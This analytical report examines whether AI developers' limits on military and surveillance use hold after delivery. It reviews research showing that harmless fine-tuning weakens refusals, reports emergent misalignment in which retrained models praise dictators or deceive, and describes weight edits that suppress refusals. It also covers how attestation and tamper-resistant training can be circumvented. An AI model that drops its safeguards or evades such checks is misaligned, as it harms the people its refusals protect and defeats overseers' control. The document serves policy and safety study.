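OpenAI says its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules in their current form because it refers to them "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the January 2023 directive by date. The sentence about human control refers to what "Department policy requires" without a date, so the Department could argue that it means the policy in force when it uses the model. The surveillance terms name particular laws but do not expressly freeze them. Howard and Versweyveld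 (2026) addressed the problem in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* within days of OpenAI's announcement.

A contract that fixes today's rules can preserve a limit after the government relaxes the law, but it can't excuse the government from a stricter law. If Congress banned agencies from buying location data next year, the ban would apply under either contract. The drawback for the Department is that it might have to follow an old rule after finding good reasons to change it. It could ask the developer to amend the contract, which would give the developer a say in whether the new policy applied to its model.

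## What does retraining do to a model's safeguards?

Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards even while a contract still requires them. Companies retrain a model for ordinary reasons, such as improving its German or its coding. Since 2023, researchers have found that this can make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

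In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models refused most harmful requests before this training. The researchers tested each model before and after it with 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that scored 5.

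One pass of training on the Alpaca dataset raised that share from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2. The Dolly dataset had a somewhat smaller effect on both models. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. Training on deliberately harmful examples weakened refusals far more, but a developer would know it was doing that.

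This happens because of what training optimises. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = − Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, xᵢ is a training prompt, aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants, and p is the probability the model gives that answer. The sum covers only the new examples. Refusals share weights with other behaviours, such as coding or translation. Training will change a weight if doing so makes the new answers more likely, even if the change also removes a refusal, because the formula has no term for lost refusals.

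A trainer can add a term that does:

loss(θ) = − Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, θ) + γ · D(θ₀, θ)

D measures how far the retrained model's responses to a set of safety prompts have moved from those of the original model, whose weights are θ₀. The number γ sets how much this movement counts compared with learning the new task. Setting γ to zero gives the earlier formula. With a large γ, the model keeps its old behaviour on those prompts but may learn the new task less well.

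*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind but measures change from the model's previous version, so the small changes it allows in each round of training could add up. Measuring from the original model avoids this.

Researchers disagree about how retraining weakens a model's safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. Others blame particular training examples that push the weights in the opposite direction from the safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this second explanation by comparing examples that conflicted strongly with the safety training, examples that barely conflicted, and random ones. All three sets did comparable damage.

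In one set of experiments, retraining on as few as 100 harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. The retrained model still produced an internal signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the last layers. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the model's reply with refusal-style words halved harmful compliance without retraining. Repair may therefore take little work for a developer that holds the weights and notices the problem.

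Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can damage a model's safeguards even if it begins by leaving the safety-critical weights alone, because its path can curve towards them. Under their assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time could do 16 times the damage. The proof assumes that the original model is already perfect at each safety skill. It is more useful for explaining why refusals can collapse suddenly than for predicting how much safety a real model will lose.

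Screening the training data won't reliably prevent retraining from weakening a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters can catch openly harmful examples but miss the harmless ones that weaken refusals.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In these experiments, the retrained models complied with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that retraining can also make a model suggest harm that nobody asked for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

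When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as the code. A developer that trains a model on offensive cyber operations might therefore do less damage to its safeguards if the examples make a legitimate purpose clear, though the experiment did not use military data.

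*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the original experiments found misaligned answers in about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's responses and about 50 per cent of those from the newer GPT-4.1. The 20 per cent figure probably overstates the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that it comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

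In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. The researchers traced the effect to a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. On this explanation, pretraining on human writing leaves a model able to imitate villains, and narrow training on bad examples makes it do so beyond the subject of those examples.

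*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the content of those pages reliably made a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not. This suggests that adding human-written documents to the training data is less risky than adding synthetic examples of an assistant behaving badly.

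Replications have made the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, on the same kind of flawed code. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. The two consistent cases each had more than 200 billion parameters, which is a worrying sign for the large models that governments buy. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with model size. It also found that deception increased fairly consistently, sometimes in models whose overall misalignment rate stayed low.

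*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but small features of the training data strongly affected the result. A few good examples seemed to correct the misaligned models almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again and again. This is a reason for caution about the OpenAI study, in which about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment entirely. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes to Minder and colleagues the broader criticism that training on a single narrow dataset poorly represents how companies train models in practice.

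A defence customer is more likely to ask for fewer refusals than for insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that training away excessive refusals could accidentally leave a defence ministry with a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They didn't test this in their experiments, which trained models on flawed code and medical data.

Wang and colleagues tested a more relevant case, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, after filtering refusals out of the training data. This version scored 7 per cent for misalignment because it failed in a few areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it did not misbehave generally. The result comes from one model, tested by the company that made it. It suggests that a model can lack refusals without acting against its users, although it will still help a user who wants to do harm.

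### Several rounds of retraining

A model in government service may go through many updates, and few researchers have measured how damage to safeguards builds up. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open-weight models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each model on 240 harmful requests.

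Every training sequence left the model less safe than it started. On average, Mistral-7B went from complying with 52.1 per cent of harmful requests to 68.7 per cent, and Llama-3-8B went from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent. Training three times on different batches of code also made both models less safe, so the damage did not depend on switching between subjects.

The order of the updates made a big difference. Llama's final rate was 19.6 per cent in the best order and 52.1 per cent in the worst. Science training added less than 5 percentage points when it came first, but 13 and 22 points in the two sequences where it came last. So a developer can't assume an update that did little harm to the original model will do as little after two other updates.

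The damage also did not always grow with each round. In one sequence, Mistral's rate reached 72.9 per cent after two rounds and dropped to 57.9 per cent after the third. A developer that compared only the last two versions would have seen an improvement, although the model was still less safe than the original.

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. Its score on a combined measure of refusals, truthfulness and bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100. A Mistral model's score fell similarly, from 88.7 to 39.2.

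There is little evidence on longer sequences. Both experiments stop after three rounds and use models far smaller than the ones governments buy. Neither tests merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models, or compression, which often stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A real product might go through both, as well as several rounds of fine-tuning. The results are too irregular to extrapolate from three changes to ten or twenty.

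### Did refusals fall only where intended?

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* gives the most detailed published figures on military refusals. Its researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which built the three military models in the comparison. They conclude that the armed forces need models designed for military use from the ground up, and their employer has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Most of their tests of military skill are also private, so outsiders can't easily check those results.

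Army veterans wrote the main set of 221 questions, choosing realistic, common ones that a model was likely to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 per cent of them, while DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered 66.7 per cent. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 per cent, but only 1.3 per cent of the questions in *ARMOR 2025*, which used a different set. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5 per cent of the main set and gave blank responses to another 12.8 per cent. The researchers think the blank responses probably came from safeguards outside the model, not from refusals it was trained to give.

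EdgeRunner 20B, which EdgeRunner had already fine-tuned for military work, still refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the model it is based on, refused 97.0 per cent. So fine-tuning does not always reduce refusals much, and a customer can pay for a specialised model and still face them.

The researchers then edited this model's weights to suppress refusals. In one version, the share of the veterans' questions it answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. Raising the answer rate to 93.1 per cent lowered scores by 14.3 per cent on military tasks and 5.6 per cent on general ones. The edited models reasoned at the same length as before but got more answers wrong.

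The edits also reduced refusals of harmful requests with no military content. The researchers had used these requests, along with harmless non-military ones, to work out which edits to make. A version with almost no editing refused 95 per cent of the harmful requests. The version that answered 69.5 per cent of the veterans' questions refused 57 per cent, and the version that answered 93.1 per cent refused 10 per cent. These two versions also scored 13 and 17.3 per cent lower, respectively, on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

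EdgeRunner's researchers say that a military model should lose only the refusals that interfere with a mission. Their edit did not achieve this, but it was designed to target refusals in general. A more selective method might do better, but these results don't show that one exists.

An agency could easily miss such a side effect. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, three rounds of ordinary retraining also cut Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, from 72.4 per cent to an average of 12.3 per cent. An agency that tested the model only on its own legitimate questions would have seen only this improvement, even though the model now complied with about a third of harmful requests.

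### What defences can preserve, and at what cost

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Qi and colleagues found that this helped only partly. Adding 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses rated most harmful from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still far above the 5.5 per cent measured before retraining. Adding 1,000 examples worked no better.

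Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared this approach with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They used the same 500 examples for both, a mixture of harmful requests to refuse and harmless ones to answer. The safety examples trained the model to give the supplied responses, while the penalty trained it to keep the original model's probabilities for each word of those responses. The table averages three of the six task orders, so its figures for ordinary retraining differ slightly from those above.

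| Percentage of requests after three rounds | Mistral: harmful, complied | Mistral: harmless, refused | Llama: harmful, complied | Llama: harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before retraining | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary retraining | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With safety examples | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With the penalty | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

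Safety examples almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but they made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless ones. That would be a very bad tradeoff for an agency that already complains about refusals. The penalty kept both models close to their original behavior. Llama remained very good at refusing harmful requests but still had a strong tendency to refuse harmless ones, and Mistral remained poor at refusing harmful requests.

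None of these defences noticeably reduced how well the models learned the three tasks. Developers therefore need to measure performance on the new task, refusal of harmful requests, and usefulness for sensitive but legitimate work, because the first two can look good even when the third has fallen sharply.

SafeAnchor combines a penalty with other protections. It identifies the directions in which changing the weights would most affect safety, and mostly keeps training for the new task from moving the weights in those directions. It then tests the model after each round and gives it extra safety training if refusals have dropped by more than 5 per cent. After three rounds, Llama-2 scored 85.2 on the combined safety measure with SafeAnchor, compared with 43.6 without protection. Its average score on the new tasks was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 without it, and each training step took about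 18 per cent longer. The best rival method scored 67.4 for safety. Guo, Wu and Yiu, who ran these tests, also developed SafeAnchor.

Springer and colleagues would expect SafeAnchor to struggle, because they argue that keeping training away from safety-critical directions fails as the training path curves. SafeAnchor may have held up because it recalculates those directions after every round. It is unknown whether it would still work after ten rounds or on a much larger model. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that two gentler training methods preserved refusals when there was little new data but became less effective as the data grew.

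Stopping training early may be enough to avoid emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models usually learned the new task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, they could stop at a point where the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. But they measured misalignment relative to models trained on secure code. If ordinary fine-tuning had weakened refusals in both sets of models, the comparison would not have revealed it.

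More targeted methods work during training by blocking the internal patterns associated with misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that one such method reduced the misalignment caused by flawed code in a 32-billion-parameter model roughly tenfold. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, another method reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Both methods require access to the model's internal activity.

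These defences protect a model only if whoever retrains it uses them. A developer can add the penalty to its own updates and compare each updated model with a fixed baseline. An agency that retrains the model without the developer can leave the penalty out. Any protection would then have to come from earlier training that made the refusals hard to remove.

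## How can a series of small concessions remove a limit?

Retraining can gradually weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it, and the people who approve the changes can lower their standards in a similar way. A developer might grant a reasonable exception, see no harm come of it, and treat it as the starting point for the next request. Two theories from accident research help explain how this happens.

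### The Challenger launches

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had found damaged O-rings after many earlier flights, but the shuttle kept flying.

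The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The space shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. Vaughan (2024) recounts in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* that engineers first found damage in 1981, judged it acceptable and thought they had fixed the cause because the next flight returned without any. She considers this first decision the critical one. From then on, the engineers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, and each case they accepted widened the range. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, likened this range to "an elastic waistband".

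In 1985 a shuttle returned with a main O-ring that had never sealed and a backup ring that was also eroded. The main ring had lost 0.171 inches, while the engineers' model had predicted a maximum of 0.090. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal hold until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. He testified that the constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though it noted that a full solution was still some time away.

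NASA's reviewers relied on the project engineers for their information, so formal reviews did not stop the gradual acceptance of shuttle damage. The warnings were also ambiguous. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that flights with little or no damage followed flights with more, and that frequent damage came to look like normal operation. NASA did ground the shuttle for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, so a limit is most at risk when no single breach looks alarming.

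Vaughan used NASA's engineering documents and over 9,000 pages of the commission's interviews, and later interviewed key people herself. She had expected to find misconduct, but Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that the apparent rule violations she examined were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". That may be too generous, because the commission found that nobody had reported the launch constraint to more senior managers, although NASA's procedures required it. Some people also recognised the danger at the time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that the company had been mistaken to accept the damage and warned of "loss of human life".

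In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return after insulating foam struck its wing at launch. Foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as routine maintenance. The accident board's diagnosis closely matched Vaughan's, but she worked on its staff, so the match is not fully independent confirmation. She compares NASA with US air traffic control, which has had similar budget problems but stayed largely safe. She attributes that safety to controllers' habit of arguing openly and their legal right, since the 1990s, to help shape changes to their work. But airliners are standardised and the shuttle was experimental, so the difference in safety may have other causes.

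### Pressure towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, studied what pushes organisations towards danger. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work as movement within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push to save money and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the third boundary, which people may not notice until they cross it.

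Several layers of protection can hide this movement, because when one layer weakens, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Some of an AI developer's staff could relax a classifier because the model refuses most harmful requests anyway, while colleagues train away some refusals because the classifier will catch the bad cases. Either change might be safe alone, but each relies on the protection that the other weakens.

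Rasmussen cites court reports on the Bhopal gas leak, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion, the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and Chernobyl. At Zeebrugge, for example, people in different parts of the shipping business made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, and none of them could easily see the combined risk. But the sample leaves out organisations that moved the same way without an accident, so the model is better at explaining accidents than at predicting them.

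Neither theory is about a customer who pushes deliberately. A government's threat to cancel a contract adds to the financial pressure Rasmussen describes, but the developer can at least see its source. A patient customer could also exploit drift by asking for one modest change at a time.

### Ten approvals

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on a set of forbidden requests, and the model refuses 98 per cent of them. The developer approves each new version if its refusal rate is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's, and every version loses exactly two points.

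| Version | Requests refused | Loss from previous version | Loss from original | Passes a five-point total limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 96% | 2 points | 2 points | Yes |
| 2 | 94% | 2 points | 4 points | Yes |
| 3 | 92% | 2 points | 6 points | No |
| 10 | 78% | 2 points | 20 points | No |

After ten approvals, the model refuses 78 per cent of the requests. Its failure rate has risen from 2 to 22 per cent, even though every change complied with the rule. A rule allowing a total loss of five percentage points from the original refusal rate would have stopped the third change.

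Each new change also looks less serious than the last. The first doubles the failure rate, from 2 to 4 per cent, while the tenth raises it from 20 to 22 per cent, a relative increase of only 10 per cent. Later losses are easier to dismiss as chance. If the testers used 500 new requests for each version, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference between the ninth and tenth versions by about two and a half points, so a reviewer could reasonably attribute a two-point loss to luck.

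A limit on the total loss works only if nobody resets the baseline. The O-ring engineers in effect reset theirs each time they accepted more damage. The limit can also miss a large loss in one category. If 5 per cent of the test requests are about tracking people, the model could start complying with all of them and its overall refusal rate would fall by only 4.9 percentage points.

### Three companies' policies

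Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but kept a rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted simple principles that people could apply widely, and that the old wording might have ruled out useful national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work on drone defences with Anduril, a weapons maker, and by February 2026 it had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", with some written limits. The breadth of the old ban is a good reason for the first change, but the later changes need separate reasons.

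Google pledged in 2018 not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both pledges. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Their argument is a reason Google might want defence work, but not a reason to think the dangers that led to the pledges had shrunk.

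Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the protections the company should have in place as its models become more capable. It originally included a pledge to pause if those protections were not ready. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

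The rewrite took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The shared date is weak evidence that the Department caused the change, because the rewrite governs how Anthropic develops its models, not what the military may do with them. In separate talks with the Department, Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two of its remaining restrictions.

None of the three companies mainly argued that the original danger was smaller than it had thought. Google and Anthropic both pointed to competition, which is the kind of pressure Rasmussen describes. But each company changed its policy in one large, public step that outsiders could criticise immediately, so these cases are better evidence of pressure than of the gradual acceptance Vaughan found at NASA. OpenAI's path from a ban on military use to a classified contract comes closest to a series of steps.

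### Project Maven

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, grew more gradually. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set it up to label objects in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google, an early contractor, said its software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". After protests by its staff, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. It had reconsidered the purpose of the work, but the Department continued with other companies.

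The military then used Maven more directly in choosing targets. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said Maven had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions. In May 2024 the Department awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources for commanders. A year later it raised the contract's maximum value to about $1.3 billion.

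The Department later added language models, including Claude and a government version of xAI's Grok, and used both during the 2026 war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, though many people were presumably working at once.

Several of these steps required new approval. Work approved the original project, the larger contracts went through procurement, and the Department tests new versions of the models it uses. Anthropic's usage policy also determined which tasks its partners could offer Claude for. These checks dealt with cost, performance or contract terms. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is for autonomous weapons, so it would not normally cover a system that only suggests targets to a person.

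The Department has not published a review of whether software it introduced to label video should later propose targets, though it may have reviewed this in secret. Sania and colleagues found that centralised security and military systems often escape formal oversight, but Maven was not one of the six systems they studied.

A developer that agreed to Maven's 2017 purpose of labeling video could have found its technology helping to select targets seven years later, without anyone having to seek its agreement again. This expansion did not necessarily break any limit, because the Department never promised that the software would only label video.

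### When is it right to relax a limit?

Some limits are too broad. For example, a ban on all military use would stop an army hospital from using a model to schedule appointments. A developer also writes its first rules before it knows what later models will do, so it should be able to correct those rules. Rasmussen argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, because people under pressure tend to erode such margins unpredictably.

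A good way to tell a justified revision from drift is to look at the reason for the change. Tests showing that a model has become reliable at a task, or experience showing that a rule mostly blocks harmless work, would provide new information about the risk. A customer's insistence or a competitor's decision to accept the same terms would not. Anthropic's argument about pausing is harder to classify, because the company claims that stopping alone would increase the danger. That may be right, but the same argument could justify dropping almost any limit that competitors don't share, so it doesn't help a developer decide which limits to keep.

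The developer also needs evidence that could count against the change. NASA treated each safe return as a sign that the O-rings were good enough. Suppose the joint had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight. There would still have been about a 38 per cent chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last returned safely. An absence of reported misuse is even weaker evidence when the developer cannot see how a customer uses its model. It also matters whether anyone can explain the results. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's engineers knew what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why it was happening.

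Another sign of drift is that the person relaxing the limit benefits from relaxing it. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready to launch and could waive his own constraint. The Challenger commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one, but Vaughan reports that safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. After the Columbia accident, the board recommended that only an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, should grant waivers. An AI developer would have a similar conflict of interest if its government sales team could approve exceptions.

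A developer can also ask whether it would have accepted all the changes at once. If OpenAI's leaders would have signed the February 2026 contract in 2023, the steps in between only delayed a decision they already supported. If they would have refused, they should be able to explain what they have since learned that makes it acceptable.

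## Which technical measures keep a developer in control after delivery?

A developer that wants a limit to last needs a way to stop others from changing the model, or at least to find out when they do. Its options depend mostly on who holds the weights and who runs the computers.

### What each form of delivery leaves the developer

A developer that hosts its own model can usually see each request and response, block some of them, replace the model and close accounts. A contract may restrict any of these powers, for example by forbidding the developer from keeping logs.

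The developer can also fine-tune a hosted model for a customer without handing over the weights. A customer's fine-tuning can override safeguards even in hosted models, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But the host can inspect the training data, add protections during training and repair the model before anyone uses it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that such defences are mainly practical for a company that controls the fine-tuning.

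When a partner hosts the model, the developer has whatever control the partner agreed to. The partner might run the developer's classifiers and report suspected misuse, or it might keep customers' requests private. To cut off one customer, the developer generally has to persuade the partner to act. The developer could end the partner's licence instead, but that might affect all of the partner's other customers.

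On an isolated government network, the developer can do very little after delivery. Anthropic says that even its security-cleared engineers can work on a deployed Claude model only if the Department gives them access and supervises them. Ending the contract would take away the government's right to use its copy but would not remove the copy from the network.

Publishing the weights gives up the most control. The developer can release a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it. It can also embed a hidden marker to help trace copies, though Tse and colleagues say such markers are harder to sustain in open models. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access over a network, and the company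 published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them for every user.

| Form of delivery | See use | Block use | Update the model | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Yes, unless the contract limits logging | Yes | Yes, unless the contract fixes the version | Yes, at once |
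| Hosted by a partner | Only what the partner shares | Only if the partner runs the developer's filters | With the partner's help | Through the partner |
| Isolated government network | Only what the government shares | Only through earlier training, or filters the government agrees to run | Can offer a new version | No, but can refuse to supply the next one |
| Open weights | No, apart from public copies and reports | Only through earlier training, which users can undo | Can publish a new version | No |

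### Keeping the weights and classifiers out of reach

A customer can't retrain a model without its weights, so a developer can prevent retraining by keeping custody of them. The developer encrypts the stored weights and lets only approved servers decrypt them. It limits which staff can reach those servers and requires more than one person to approve any copying. It can also cap how much data leaves the servers. A large model's weights take up far more space than its answers, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out under the cap.

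Custody does not stop a customer from training another model to imitate the hosted one's answers. It also offers no protection if the developer agrees to retrain the model or a court forces it to.

A classifier can prevent particular uses if the customer can't change its settings or reach the model without going through it. The developer's server checks each request, passes it to the model if it is acceptable, and checks the answer before sending it back.

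The developer also has to decide whether, when the classifier breaks down, the system should stop answering or carry on without the check. A bank would probably accept a short outage, while a military unit might not be able to.

OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers in its cloud service for the Department. On an isolated network, the government would run the classifiers, so they would restrain it only as long as it left them on.

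### Proving which version is running

A developer that no longer holds the only copy can still make changes detectable. A cryptographic signature does this by tying a model's files to the version the developer released:

1. The developer runs the finished files, including the weights and settings, through a mathematical function that produces a short code called a hash. Changing even one weight produces a different hash.
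2. It signs the hash with a secret key that nobody else has.
3. Before loading the model, the customer's computer calculates the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key.
4. If the hashes differ, the computer raises an alarm or refuses to load the model.

A signature makes it possible to detect a change to a model, but it doesn't stop the altered model from running unless the loading software enforces the check. A government that runs its own network can replace that software. Signatures are more useful for protecting the government against outsiders, because it can check that nobody swapped the files in transit. They don't address the Department's fear that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a new version, since Anthropic would sign that version too.

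Hardware attestation gives an inspector evidence of what a machine is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. As the machine starts, the chip records the hash of each program that loads, and one of those programs records the hash of the model. The inspector sends the machine a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the recorded hashes. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The inspector compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

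If an agency fine-tunes its copy of a model to refuse less, an attestation report from the machine running it would contain a hash that doesn't match the approved version's, even if the agency had switched off the signature check. But the agency could run the altered copy on a second machine and let the inspector examine only the one running the approved version. Attestation also doesn't show what people use an approved version for. And researchers have defeated some of the chips that produce these reports when they had physical access to the machine, which the agency would have.

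A developer can use attestation to block modified systems as well as detect them, by delivering the weights encrypted and releasing the decryption key only to machines that report an approved version. However, whoever controls the key can also stop the model from restarting after a reboot, which makes this a kind of remote shut-off. If the government holds the key, the developer can't shut the model off this way, but it also can't block modified versions.

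An isolated network also creates a practical problem, because the reports have to leave it. The two sides could agree to let a cleared inspector take the reports out by hand, but the government could withdraw that permission.

### Training a model to resist retraining

If the government holds the weights, the developer's remaining option is to make them resistant to tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes the best-known attempt, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

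They begin by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Then they repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove it, and adjust the original weights so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise:

a · R(attack(θ)) + b · K(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after the simulated attacker has retrained it. R is high if the attack succeeded, and K is high if the original model has lost ordinary abilities. The numbers a and b set how much each matters. The second term keeps the trained model useful, which is necessary because a model full of random noise would resist any attack perfectly.

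The choice of R made a big difference. When the researchers tried to increase the attacker's errors, the model learned to cause large errors in the first few steps of retraining, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, it worked better to train the model so that, after an attack, it would be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden material. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout its training.

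Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They assumed that an attacker would not use a significant fraction of the computing power used to pretrain the model, but a government might well do so.

Later tests of TAR were much less favourable. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a 2024 study led by Xiangyu Qi and another in 2025 found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

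In *TamperBench*, the newest broad comparison, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 training set-ups and chose the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10 per cent. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

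Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 without added defences, and the TAR version scored 0.12 lower. But TAR cut the model's score on the general test from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack. The model lost some of those points by ignoring the required answer format, but it lost most of them by giving wrong answers, so a customer would be unlikely to accept it.

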